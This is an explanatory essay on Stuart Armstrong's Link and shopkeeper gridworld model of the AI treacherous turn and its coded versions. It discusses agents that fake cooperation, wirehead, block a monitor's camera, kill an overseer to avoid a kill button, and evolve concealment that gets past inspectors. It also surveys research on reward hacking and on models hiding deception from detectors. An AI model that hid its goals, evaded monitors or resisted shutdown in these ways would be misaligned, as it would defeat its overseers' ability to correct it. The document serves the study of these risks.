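# The Link and Shopkeeper Model of the Treacherous Turn and Its Gridworld Implementation

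## The treacherous turn and the reinforcement learning behind the model

The Link and shopkeeper model is an imaginary world that Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, described in a January 2016 blog post, with pictures in the style of the video game *The Legend of Zelda: A Link to the Past*. An agent called Link earns hearts by fetching crystals for a shopkeeper, whose machine makes them. Link could collect far more hearts by killing the shopkeeper and running the machine alone. Armstrong designed this world to illustrate the treacherous turn, a scenario in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. Programmers later coded versions of the world and trained learning agents in them.

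### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The relevant passage, which also circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, is mostly a story. Over some decades, AI takes over trains, cars and military vehicles. When accidents happen, engineers build smarter systems that have fewer of them, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox (a closed environment where it can do no damage) and finds that its behaviour improves as its intelligence rises. The researchers let it out, and disaster follows. The safety trend in the story is real, but it reverses when the AI becomes strong enough to win. Bostrom writes that the AI then strikes "without warning or provocation".

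The *Treacherous Turn* entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, gives two reasons why an AI with goals unlike ours would cooperate while it is weak. First, a weak agent gets more by working with others than by fighting them, and it may seem to them to care about their interests. Once it can take what it wants by force, it no longer gains from cooperating. Second, operators can shut a weak agent down or change its goals. Either would stop it from pursuing its present goals, so it has reason to appear friendly until it can resist.

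These reasons usually appear together, but they require different amounts of deceit. Trade requires none, since a mercenary can openly work for pay. The threat of shutdown rewards concealment, because operators act on what they believe about the agent. Armstrong's world contains both, since the shopkeeper pays Link in hearts and also holds a button that kills him.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates the treacherous turn with *King Lear*. Lear decides to divide his kingdom among his daughters according to how much each says she loves him. Two flatter him, receive the land and then turn on him. While he still has the kingdom to give away, flattery is the best move for both a loving daughter and a scheming one, so he can learn very little from their speeches.

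Bostrom warns against assuming that a treacherous turn always involves a plan to survive and strike later. An AI might accept its own termination if it calculates that the programmers will build a successor with similar goals. It might also start with no plan at all. In Bostrom's example, an AI wants to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it can do so only by giving useful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Its goal hasn't changed, but it has more ways to achieve it. Link resembles this AI more than one that plans its betrayal from the start, because Link's goal is hearts throughout.

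### How much good behaviour proves

If weak systems cooperate whatever their goals, their cooperation is poor evidence of what those goals are. For example, suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to have good or bad goals. Suppose also that systems with good goals pass a safety test 99 times in 100, while systems with bad goals, cooperating for strategic reasons, pass 97 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of good goals by 99/97, which raises the evaluator's confidence that the system has good goals from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent.

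The test is more informative if some of the bad systems are clumsy. If half of them pass only one time in ten, a single pass raises confidence to about 65 percent. A second pass raises it only to about 67 percent, because most of the clumsy systems have already failed while the strategic ones keep passing. The test's value therefore depends heavily on how common clumsiness would be. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects it to be the norm, a prediction known as the "sordid stumble".

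The legal scholar John Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument may prove too much. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares it with a reply that some religious philosophers give to the problem of evil. They hold that humans know too little to conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that an AI is benevolent from its seeming so under repeated testing, and both arguments appeal to a mind that can see much further than ours. Danaher asks whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom, and finds no clear sign in Bostrom's book that it would.

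That complaint is fair against the strongest version of the claim, that no observation could ever count as evidence. The evaluator's arithmetic supports the more modest claim that passing a test is weak evidence when the system has a motive to pass and can tell what the testers are looking for. Other evidence, such as an inspection of the system's internal workings, could still change the odds substantially.

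### Learning from reward

Link is a reinforcement learning agent, and a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat can illustrate the basic terms. The *agent* is the program that steers the vacuum. The *state* is the program's situation at a given moment, including where the vacuum and the crumbs are and whether the owner is at home. An *action* is one of the moves available to the program, such as rolling forward or turning left. After each action the program receives a *reward*, a number that the designers have tied to some event. The reward might be +1 whenever the dirt sensor registers a crumb and −0.1 for every move, to discourage unnecessary moves. An *episode* is one cleaning round, after which everything returns to its starting position. The *policy* is the rule by which the program chooses an action in each state.

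Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward rises. If an episode lasts T moves and the reward after move t is r(t), the total is

G = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T),

and the learner looks for the policy with the highest average G. (Many methods also count distant rewards for somewhat less than immediate ones.) At first the machine moves more or less at random. It then repeats what has paid and drops what has not, while still trying something new now and then.

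Researchers often shrink such problems to a *gridworld*, a board of square tiles on which the agent moves one tile per step. Gridworlds are crude, but they take little compute and make it easy to see what happened. Safety researchers still use them. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), for example, includes experiments on a 6-by-6 grid where the agent can push a box irretrievably into a corner, and on a 7-by-8 grid with a button that disables the mechanism for interrupting the agent.

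The vacuum cleaner's reward depends on the dirt sensor, not on whether the floor is clean. In a flat with 20 crumbs and a round of 100 moves, perfect cleaning earns 20 − 10 = 10 points. If bumping into the sofa leg makes the sensor register a crumb that is not there, and each bump takes two moves, a machine that spends the whole round at the sofa leg earns 50 − 10 = 40 points. Given enough trials, a competent learner will end up at the sofa leg. This is *wireheading*, in which the agent takes control of its own reward signal and neglects the work that the signal was supposed to measure. Link wireheads by operating the heart machine directly.

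Wireheading is an extreme case of agents exploiting gaps between the reward and the designers' intentions, a common problem that also occurs in language models. In *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on five games, each with a built-in loophole. The models consistently learned to exploit the loopholes, even though nothing in the training was malicious.

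With one more change, the flat example illustrates the treacherous turn. The owner, when at home, now switches the machine off as soon as it starts bumping the sofa, and the machine forfeits the rest of the round. The best policy is then to clean while the owner is in and bump the sofa while the owner is out. Both behaviours come from one policy and one reward function, because the policy assigns different actions to different states, though a visitor who saw both might think the machine had changed its goals or had been hiding them. A treacherous turn in reinforcement learning works the same way, except that the agent's behaviour depends on its own strength instead of the owner's presence.

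How the agent arrives at such a policy strongly affects whether an observer can detect it. A learner that works purely by trial and error has to bump the sofa with the owner at home, probably many times, before it learns to wait, and an attentive owner would notice. *AI Risk Demos*, an essay on simple demonstrations of this kind, contrasts such learners with agents that plan, which use a model of their environment to search through possible sequences of moves before making any. A planner can find the harmful strategy without ever having tried it, so there are no failed attempts to observe.

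### Why a toy model

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on AI risk, had the idea of putting these arguments into miniature worlds, so that people could analyse them without what Armstrong called loaded concepts, such as "autonomy", "consciousness" or "intentionality". Such words make the arguments easy to dismiss, because a sceptic can answer that machines have no intentions and turn the conversation to the philosophy of mind. A grid has only rules, moves and rewards, so the sceptic has to say which rule is unrealistic.

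Armstrong's first attempt, in September 2015, was *A toy model of the control problem*. A robot pushes blocks towards a hole. Its programmer wants exactly one block in the hole, and a controller with a camera switches the robot off as soon as it detects one there. Because the environment is noisy, each block in the hole secures the robot's reward with a probability of only 0.99. With n blocks the probability is 1 − 0.01ⁿ, or 0.99 for one block, 0.9999 for two and very nearly 1 for all six. Disobeying therefore gains the robot only about one hundredth of a reward, but that is enough if the penalty for moving is close to zero. The robot's best plan is to park one block in front of the camera, push the others into the hole unseen, and finally push the last one in.

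Armstrong concluded that the control problem "is not about consciousness or even particularly about autonomy". He added that an agent with no model of the controller could learn the trick by trial and error. In a running version, a simple neural-network learner does discover it, after perhaps 100,000 trials according to *AI Risk Demos*.

*Treacherous turns in the wild* recounts a similar episode that involved no reward-seeking agent. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to keep simulated organisms from replicating too fast, so he had his system measure each mutant in an isolated test environment and delete those that replicated faster than their parents. The test failed because the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and pause replication there, though it would be a stretch to call this lying.

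The model's simplicity drew objections from readers of the 2015 post. One asked why anybody would give the robot a reward so far from what the programmer wanted when a correct one was easy to write. Another pointed out that somebody would surely notice the robot learning to misbehave long before it got all six blocks in. Both objections are right about the toy model. It is harder to say whether they apply to large systems, where the correct reward may not be easy to write and the agent may be able to plan. Armstrong's follow-up, *Toy model convergent instrumental goals*, acknowledges that simple environments are good for illustrating a concept, but that the pressure on agents to seize control is generally much stronger in rich ones.

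### From the post to the programs

Armstrong applied Tallinn's suggestion to the treacherous turn a few months later. LessWrong's index of *Treacherous Turn* posts dates his Link and shopkeeper post to 8 January 2016. The post was a thought experiment with pictures and no code. Trazzi (2018) released a working program in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* on 28 July 2018, partly because he knew of no simulation in which an agent killed its supervisor. His agent learned to serve the shopkeeper early in each episode and kill him late in it.

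The next substantial work, *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025), came from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory on 11 April 2025. It replaced Trazzi's simple learner, which stores its estimates in a table, with neural networks. The turn did not appear by itself, and the team produced it only by deliberately training it in. The work was part of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting hidden behaviours planted in neural networks. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the same result.

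In Armstrong's 2016 post, Link turns on the shopkeeper when Link knows how to defeat the shopkeeper and the shopkeeper does not see it coming. An ordinary bow lies somewhere on the map from the beginning, and the shopkeeper has to let Link pick it up because some of the crystals sit behind ice that only arrows can break. Link may therefore go on fetching crystals for a long time after getting the bow. The model is usually summarized as Link cooperating until it gets a weapon, and Ashcraft and colleagues introduce the post in roughly this way, with an environment in which the agent eventually receives a weapon. That summary fits Trazzi's program better, because halfway through every episode Link receives a "bow of light" that never fails to kill the shopkeeper. Even in that program, though, Link carries a less reliable bow from the first step.

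## The 2016 thought experiment: Link, the shopkeeper and the bow

Armstrong introduced the parts of his world one at a time, and each new part changes which strategy brings Link the most hearts. Link also receives a small penalty for every turn it doesn't collect a heart, so it has reason to hurry.

### Building the world

At first there are only crystals, a hole and a machine. Link can roam the whole map and pick up crystals, and the shopkeeper wants them dropped in the nearby hole. When Link drops one in, the shopkeeper can use the machine to make a heart appear beside Link. If there were nothing else in the world, Link's best strategy would be to carry crystals to the hole as fast as possible.

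However, Link can operate the machine too. Its best strategy is then to stay at the machine making hearts and ignore the crystals. This is a mild form of wireheading. The shopkeeper gets no more crystals but is not harmed.

To prevent this, a barrier of ice blocks goes up around the shopkeeper and the machine. Link cannot get through the ice, so its best option is again to fetch crystals. To an observer, it behaves just as it did at the start, but it would now leave for the machine if the ice melted.

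The bow lies somewhere on the map. Its arrows destroy ice blocks and kill other agents, including the shopkeeper. Link should now find the bow, shoot a hole in the barrier and run the machine. It could kill the shopkeeper on the way, but it has little reason to, because the shopkeeper can't stop it.

The kill button makes it a bad gamble to break through the barrier in front of a living shopkeeper. When the shopkeeper presses it, Link dies at once, returns to its basic state and loses a large number of hearts. Link can instead keep fetching crystals indefinitely, or shoot the shopkeeper before the shopkeeper reaches the button and then take the machine. Which option is better depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of killing the shopkeeper in time.

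So the button meant to protect the shopkeeper also gives Link its reason to kill him. Armstrong makes a related point in *Toy model convergent instrumental goals*, where he varies the goal of a block-pushing robot. Even a robot with exactly the same goal as its controller would kill the controller if it could do so safely and saw any chance of being switched off before it finished the job. Link's desire for hearts makes the conflict worse, but an off switch can create conflict even when the goals match.

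### A weapon that is also a tool

In Armstrong's last addition, some of the crystals are behind ice, and only arrows can free them. The shopkeeper would lose little by pressing the button to kill Link as soon as he picked up the bow if it were only a weapon. But as Ashcraft and colleagues point out, Link can collect many more crystals with the bow than without it, so killing him at that point would leave the shopkeeper with fewer crystals.

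The share of crystals behind ice depends on the map, and Armstrong gave no numbers. If it were one in ten, banning the bow would lose few crystals and a cautious shopkeeper ought to do it, but if it were nine in ten, the ban would remove most of the reason for employing Link. The shopkeeper stands for humans and their automated safeguards, and the bow stands for any ability that is both useful for the work and dangerous to them. In that reading, the shopkeeper must decide how much useful work to give up for safety.

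### Why precautions raise the stakes

Armstrong noticed that each precaution makes it harder for Link to misbehave but makes any misbehaviour worse. Before there was a barrier or a button, Link misbehaved by walking to a machine, and the shopkeeper lost some crystals. With both in place, the only effective way for Link to get the maximum number of hearts is to kill the shopkeeper first.

This happens because the precautions block Link's routes to the machine without changing Link's goal. They block the easy, harmless routes first, leaving a route that defeats the precautions themselves. The pattern depends on such a route existing. If nothing on the map could break ice, the barrier alone would keep Link from the machine, and Link would fetch crystals forever.

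The observation also doesn't count against taking precautions. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of misbehaviour from 50% to 1% but makes the resulting damage ten times as bad. The expected damage still falls to a fifth. This is less reassuring if the damage is irreversible, because the shopkeeper has no chance to learn from his mistake once Link has shot him.

### The range rule

In the world as drawn, the shopkeeper can stay safe with very little supervision. Only the bow can break ice or kill, so a simple rule about the bow is enough, such as Armstrong's "don't bring the bow within range of me". The shopkeeper presses the button if Link breaks the rule. Link can still use the bow on distant ice, and the shopkeeper keeps those crystals.

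A reader of *A toy model of the control problem* had proposed a similar fix for Armstrong's earlier world, in which a robot hides its misdeeds by parking a block in front of a camera. The fix was to switch the robot off whenever something obstructs the camera's view. Both rules work because each world's author built in only one way to cheat, and it is obvious.

The range rule slows Link down even in the small world. The hole is close to the shopkeeper, so Link would presumably have to put the bow down before each delivery and fetch it again afterwards, incurring the time penalty on every trip. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the rule could fail in a more complicated setting if the shopkeeper doesn't know whether Link has the bow, or if Link needs to come within range to do its work well.

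Armstrong's own reason for distrusting the rule is more general. After the simple map, he showed a much busier one, then asked the reader to imagine worlds so complex that nobody could list the available actions. In such a world the shopkeeper can't tell when Link has become able to do harm, because the danger may not look like an arrow aimed at someone. To keep the argument manageable, he replaced the bow with a "cheat code", a sequence of ten steps that eliminates the shopkeeper. Link knows many cheat codes and uses most of them to get crystals. The shopkeeper knew to watch the bow, but can't tell in advance what a given code is for, and banning all of them would stop much of the useful work.

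Forbidding each dangerous action as it comes to light tends to go badly, as Armstrong explains in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In his example, a cleaning robot in a hurry knocks over a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and after they forbid that, a red one. The robot took the forbidden action because it scored well, and very similar actions probably score well too. One reader objected that no competent designer would write so narrow a rule, but another gave a real example. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found that damaged warships could swap places with the fuel ships in the rear. The organisers changed the rules to make the swap slower. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and one new design involved a damaged ship that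 sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

The organisers could try again the following year. The shopkeeper is in a worse position because he may never hear about any loophole Link finds after the first.

A commenter on the 2016 post suggested that the shopkeeper stop looking for signs of danger and assume that Link already has some deadly ability. The shopkeeper could then offer a heart for every ability Link discloses. This might well reveal many minor tricks, but it would work less well for the ability that matters most. A secret that gives Link the machine is worth far more than one heart, so the shopkeeper would have to offer him more than the machine is worth.

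### The monster's arrow

LessWrong user SoerenE proposed a scene in which the danger to the shopkeeper is hard to see even on a small map (*All of SoerenE's Comments + Replies*). The shopkeeper stands at the left behind ice. A monster at the far right shoots arrows along the same row, and Link stands between them and shoots back. Link seems to be heroically taking arrows meant for the shopkeeper, and the ice is still intact.

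Link then steps aside. The monster's next arrow flies past and breaks the ice, and Link shoots the shopkeeper through the gap. To check whether the shopkeeper could react in time, SoerenE assumed that arrows fly three times as fast as anyone walks and that the kill button is one tile north of the shopkeeper. If an arrow crosses one tile per unit of time, the shopkeeper needs three units to reach the button.

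| Time | Monster's arrow | Link | A shopkeeper who runs at time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flies west towards Link | Starts to step north | Sets off for the button |
| 1 | Narrowly misses Link | Has moved a third of a tile; shoots west | Is a third of the way there |
| 2 | Destroys the ice | Has an arrow in flight | Is two thirds of the way there |
| 3 | | Hits the shopkeeper | Reaches the button |

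The shopkeeper must therefore decide to run by time 0, when Link has only started to step out of the way of an arrow, as any sensible ally would. Link's first hostile act is to shoot at time 1, and a shopkeeper who waits for it would reach the button at time 4, one unit too late.

Running at time 0 doesn't save the shopkeeper either. The button and the arrow then take effect at the same time, so Link is reset and the shopkeeper dies. SoerenE considered this an excellent result for Link, which is penalized once and can then collect hearts without limit, though this assumes that Link would reach the machine again after being reset to its basic state. If the shopkeeper runs as soon as Link moves, Link can also step back and block the arrow, and would then look entirely loyal.

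The exact tie depends on SoerenE's numbers, since Armstrong never said where the button was or how fast arrows flew. But a closer button alone would not save the shopkeeper. Even if it is right under the shopkeeper's hand and the shopkeeper presses it the instant Link shoots, Link dies with its arrow already in the air and the monster's arrow about to clear the ice. To survive, the shopkeeper has to act before Link shoots, based on a sidestep.

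The range rule would forbid this scene, because Link is holding a bow two tiles from the shopkeeper. But a shopkeeper who enforced it would send away the only defender during an attack. SoerenE liked including an enemy in the scenario for this reason. A clever AI could steer events until the shopkeeper had to choose between trusting it and dying.

### How readers received it, and what nobody ran

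One reader wrote that the pictures made the subject feel like something that could happen now rather than science fiction, and that the Terminator is easier to dismiss as unreal than a computer game. Trazzi later cited this reaction to explain the model's appeal. The reaction is evidence that the pictures were persuasive, but not that the scenario is likely.

Another reader asked for a playable version, with real code and videos of Link making naive attempts at murder. A further suggestion was to have the player, as Link, think up more and more complicated ways to trick the shopkeeper. This was meant to correct the common mistake of imagining an AI that misses tricks one could think of oneself. One commenter offered to help with the programming but had no time to write the whole thing, and another thought the model needed clarifying first.

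The second commenter had a point, since nobody ran the Link model in 2016. A program would have needed the size of the map, the number of crystals, the range of an arrow and the penalty for dying, none of which Armstrong had specified. It would also have needed a rule for when the shopkeeper presses the button.

Such decisions can change what a model shows. Armstrong's block-pushing world did get a running version, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes in *DQN agent in toy control problem*. Gwern and a collaborator had to decide what happens when the robot pushes two blocks in a row, and they ended each run after 1,000 steps in case the robot jammed every block against a wall. They also lowered the chance of a reward from 0.99 to 0.8 because learning was very slow at 0.99. In their program, the robot can earn a reward for each block that reaches the hole, whereas Armstrong's robot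 could never earn more than one. Fooling the camera was worth about a hundredth of a reward in Armstrong's description but is worth several whole rewards in the program.

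## What a turn requires, and how selection could produce hidden intentions

Armstrong asked what has to be true for Link to turn on the shopkeeper, and how a Link with no wish to deceive anyone could get to that point. Most summaries of his post stop before these questions, at the kill button. Both questions are about the second half of the treacherous turn. He took the first half for granted because nearly every AI design, safe or dangerous, starts out cooperating under human control.

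### Five conditions

By Armstrong's account, Link takes over the heart machine only if five things are true:

1. Link has the ability to subvert the shopkeeper's control, possibly by killing him.
2. Link knows that it has this ability and knows how to use it.
3. Link wants to subvert the shopkeeper's control.
4. The shopkeeper is unaware that Link has the ability, the knowledge and the desire.
5. Link knows that the shopkeeper is unaware and so will not try to stop it.

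Everything on the list except the ability, which is a matter of strength, concerns what Link and the shopkeeper know or want. Armstrong described the turn as essentially a competition of knowledge and information.

The list is a little stricter than necessary, because the shopkeeper has no reason to press the button if he is ignorant of even one of the three things. In the small world with the bow, he can see the weapon and has probably watched Link break ice with it, so only the desire is hidden. A shopkeeper who knows that Link wants to get at the machine, but thinks Link can't, is in just as much danger. His ignorance also matters only while he can still act. In SoerenE's scene with the monster's arrow, he learns everything when Link shoots, which is too late.

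Link could also turn without knowing what the shopkeeper suspects, since a reckless Link might attack and get lucky. A careful Link would wait until it was fairly sure, so it would give much less warning.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether ordinary training could produce AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power, lists different requirements. The AI has to understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It also has to care about what happens after the current episode ends, and believe that scoring well now will bring it, or other AIs, more power later. These requirements explain why an AI would play along for a long time. They don't include the ability to win or an overseer who suspects nothing, so an AI could meet all of them and never get a chance to turn. Armstrong's conditions describe the moment of betrayal, and he needed a separate argument for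 how Link reaches that point.

### What the cheat code takes for granted

Armstrong reasoned that in a rich enough world, a skilled enough Link will acquire some deadly ability, or the potential for one, in a way that the shopkeeper can't immediately detect. The cheat code, the ten-step sequence that eliminates the shopkeeper, lets the argument assume this, so the map, the ice and the bow no longer matter. The remaining questions are whether Link knows what the sequence does, whether it wants to use it, and whether the shopkeeper can find out.

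This is a large assumption. Armstrong stipulates that an AI could overpower its makers, so his model won't persuade anyone who doubts that. The stipulation lets him discuss Link's intentions without first settling how powerful Link is.

The shopkeeper still has one good chance to detect the attack. He can't recognise a deadly code by studying it, but Link can, and the knowledge it needs for the attack must be somewhere in its program. If the shopkeeper extracts that knowledge, he learns which code is deadly.

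### Selection in place of mind-reading

To time an attack well, Link would have to estimate what the shopkeeper believes about it. Those beliefs depend partly on what the shopkeeper thinks Link believes about him, and so on without end. Armstrong considered this problem unsolved and avoided it by having only the shopkeeper model Link. Link instead adapts by mutation and selection. Its design changes at random, and versions that please the shopkeeper more multiply faster. Link ends up motivated partly to get hearts and partly to please the shopkeeper.

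This shopkeeper is much better equipped than the one on the map. He can read all of Link's source code, may have recordings of its behaviour, knows something about neural networks, and can run tests. But his capacity is limited, and Armstrong made him static, so he never gets better at inspecting.

A static inspector makes things easier for Link, and so does what Armstrong called "super-evolution", a search that finds new solutions far more efficiently than the small steps of natural evolution. He was also willing to assume ordinary evolution with a lot of time and some chance of arbitrarily large mutations. Under those conditions every possible design eventually appears, including one that attacks immediately, so which designs last matters much more than which ones appear. Armstrong asked whether a treacherous turn was "possible or likely" in this model and answered that it seemed to be,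 but his argument supports "possible" much better than "likely".

### How rudeness goes into hiding

The story starts with a Link that means no harm. Some of the agents it deals with respond faster to insults, so moderate rudeness brings in crystals sooner. The shopkeeper thinks rudeness is an early sign of misbehaviour and shuts down any Link inclined to it. Armstrong's first assumption is that the shopkeeper dislikes some behaviours, like this one, that help Link achieve its goals safely. This is easy to accept, since anyone who relies on warning signs will have some false alarms. The assumption is also narrower than necessary, because behaviour that is both profitable and truly bad, such as cheating on a test, would create the same pressure to hide.

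Armstrong's second assumption is that the shopkeeper can't follow everything Link does or fully understand its motives. If the shopkeeper could, Armstrong wrote, there would be no AI risk problem. The third assumption is that some mutations produce behaviour that is harder for the shopkeeper to detect, perhaps because it comes from a part of the code he reads poorly.

An inspector's mistakes are only a problem if they follow a pattern. For example, suppose a polite Link collects 10 crystals per round and a rude one collects 15. Each Link leaves copies in proportion to its crystals, but leaves none if the shopkeeper shuts it down.

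| Type of Link | Crystals per round | Chance of shutdown | Average copies (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Openly rude | 15 | 90% | 1.5 |
| Quietly rude | 15 | 10% | 13.5 |

Rudeness is an advantage if the chance of shutdown is below one in three. A shopkeeper who catches a random half of all rude Links therefore ends up with a polite population, even though he misses the other half. The shopkeeper in the table catches nearly all of the openly rude Links but few of the quietly rude ones, so the quiet ones take over. If they start as one in a thousand among polite Links, they equal the polite ones in number after about 23 generations and make up more than 99 percent of the population after 40.

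Armstrong's fourth assumption is that the most successful Links in the long run will be safe but partly hidden from the shopkeeper. With these numbers, this assumption follows from the first three. The shopkeeper gets more crystals than before but knows less about how he gets them.

Penalising detected misbehaviour in language models can have the same effect, though it doesn't always. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that models under pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives this result as a reason for not applying such pressure. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) penalised detected deception and found that some training set-ups produced honest models, while others produced models that concealed their deception.

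Patterned mistakes seem to explain much of the difference. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a reward scheme much like the shopkeeper's, with 2 points for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it caught. If every lie had the same two-in-three chance of being caught, lying would earn 0 points on average, compared with 1 for the truth. But with one of the paper's two training methods, models trained against detectors of about that quality lied in the great majority of their answers, because they had found lies that the detector tended to miss. Detectors that caught more than 90 percent of lies generally led to honest models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested the point more directly by comparing real monitors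 with simulated ones that made random mistakes. The simulated monitors curbed cheating at least as well, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training began.

Armstrong's fifth assumption is that the concealment keeps growing. Once Link hides its rudeness, it also has to hide the deception, which is worse because the shopkeeper is presumably looking for it. In the table, the pressure to hide better seems to weaken as Link improves. Cutting the chance of shutdown from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the number of copies from 13.5 to 14.85, a gain of 10 percent. Cutting it again to 0.1 percent adds less than 1 percent. If the shopkeeper doesn't improve, Link should end up hiding only about well enough to get past him. The pressure stays strong only if the shopkeeper keeps improving, in which case he might catch Link.

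Charles Ofria eventually stopped his digital organisms from evading his test, as *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes. He had been screening out fast replicators in a test environment, and the organisms had evolved to pause their replication there. They recognised the test because it always gave them the same inputs, so Ofria gave it the same random mix of inputs as the real environment. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms then began to perform them only some of the time. One that did so half of the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could still replicate fast afterwards. Ofria finally tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

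This is good evidence that selection can produce concealment without any intention to deceive. It is also evidence that the inspector can catch up. But Ofria could measure fast replication repeatedly, which gave him an advantage over the shopkeeper, who can die only once. The organisms also hid only the trait that selection favoured, whereas Link has to go on to acquire a different kind of secret.

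### From small secrets to dangerous goals

Armstrong's sixth assumption is that the machinery for hiding rudeness will come to hide dangerous goals too. He wrote that Link will use the machinery this way, or that evolution will allow it to, which are different claims. Hidden rudeness earns crystals every round, but a hidden wish to seize the heart machine earns nothing until Link acts on it, so selection is at best neutral toward it. If the wish reduces Link's earnings at all, selection works against it. For example, if it distracts Link enough to lose 1 percent of its crystals, then after 500 generations the ratio of Links with the wish to otherwise identical Links without it would have fallen to less than a hundredth of its starting value.

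*Scheming AIs* uses the word "slack" for the room that training leaves for less than maximal performance. It compares a low-slack regime to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind, and a high-slack one to a firm where people can drink martinis at lunch. An idle secret goal could survive for a long time under high slack, but under low slack it could survive only if it barely reduced performance.

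The simplest way to close this gap is to use a goal Link already has. Its desire for hearts becomes dangerous without any new mutation once Link can reach the machine, and Armstrong listed that desire among the goals Link might hide. This makes the sixth assumption much more believable, but it makes the story about rudeness less important, because Link's concealment then only covers a goal it had all along.

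A dangerous goal might even improve Link's service, if Link understands that the shopkeeper resets Links that disappoint him. Selection would then copy the goal along with the good service it motivates. *Scheming AIs* discusses a version of this idea as the "goal-guarding hypothesis". But the idea requires Link to understand its own situation, which random mutation doesn't guarantee.

There is some evidence from language models on whether small misdeeds lead to larger ones. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the models could pass only by cheating. Those that learned to cheat did worse on a set of misalignment tests, including one in which the model could frame a human colleague. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating showed some misaligned behaviour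 but scored 0 percent on the main measure of misalignment.

Honesty can spread in the same way. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2025) trained models to admit small factual errors, and the models became much more likely to admit to hidden objectives when questioned. These results support the idea that behavior learned in small matters can extend to large ones, but the mechanism seems different from Armstrong's. The models carried a general tendency from one setting to another, whereas Armstrong's Link builds a tool for hiding one thing and then uses it to hide something else.

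### A takeover that selection cannot reward

The seventh assumption is that Link eventually becomes powerful enough to subvert the shopkeeper's control, and does so. Armstrong suggested that Link might choose to attack once it had gained enough hidden understanding of the world and of the shopkeeper. Alternatively, a random mutation might make it attack when it happened to be strong enough.

Selection can't do much to prepare Link for this, because it only acts on what has already happened. The shopkeeper copies Links that have pleased him, and no Link gets extra copies for a murder it will commit later. Once he is dead he copies nobody, so no line of Links can get better at takeovers through practice. Trazzi's program contains no concealment, and it also avoids this problem, because each episode starts with a living shopkeeper and the learner can collect the reward for killing him again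 and again.

*Scheming AIs* makes a similar point about machine learning. Training directly pressures a model to do well only within an episode. If a takeover would take at least six months and an episode is shorter, a model that cares only about reward within the episode has no incentive to work towards a takeover. A wish to take over would have to be a by-product of something that training favours for other reasons.

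The random mutation is therefore unlikely to produce a turn that comes without warning. It would trigger an attack at an arbitrary moment, usually a bad one. If such attacks succeeded one time in 20, there would be 19 failures on average before the first success, and even a fairly unintelligent shopkeeper would learn from those failures.

Choosing to attack is more plausible. Link uses many cheat codes to get crystals, so selection can favour a general ability to work out what a long sequence of moves will do. The same ability would let it identify the deadly sequence without trying it. But Link would also have to judge whether the shopkeeper suspects anything, which is the mind-reading problem Armstrong set aside. His evolutionary argument explains reasonably well how Link could come to have hidden intentions, but not how it could come to reason about the shopkeeper, which a well-timed attack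 requires.

### Hidden before dangerous

Armstrong stressed the order of these changes. If Link became dangerous while it was still transparent, the shopkeeper would shut it down immediately, so Link has to learn to hide first. On this path, the order rules out the sordid stumble, in which an AI reveals its bad values before it can hide them. Armstrong applied "safe" to the whole arrangement of Link's goals, its internal procedures and the shopkeeper's precautions, so a Link with bad goals can count as safe as long as the precautions hold.

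The best time to catch Link is therefore when it has started hiding things but does not yet have anything terrible to hide. At that stage, though, the shopkeeper would find Link covering up only a few insults, and he might well decide that this was too trivial to worry about.

The order isn't quite as strict as Armstrong made it sound. Since he allowed arbitrarily large mutations, Link could become hidden and dangerous in one step. A more realistic exception is a shopkeeper who repairs a bad Link instead of getting rid of it, because the danger then comes first and the repair can hide it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code, which tends to make models misbehave in many other ways, and then retrained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard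 tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

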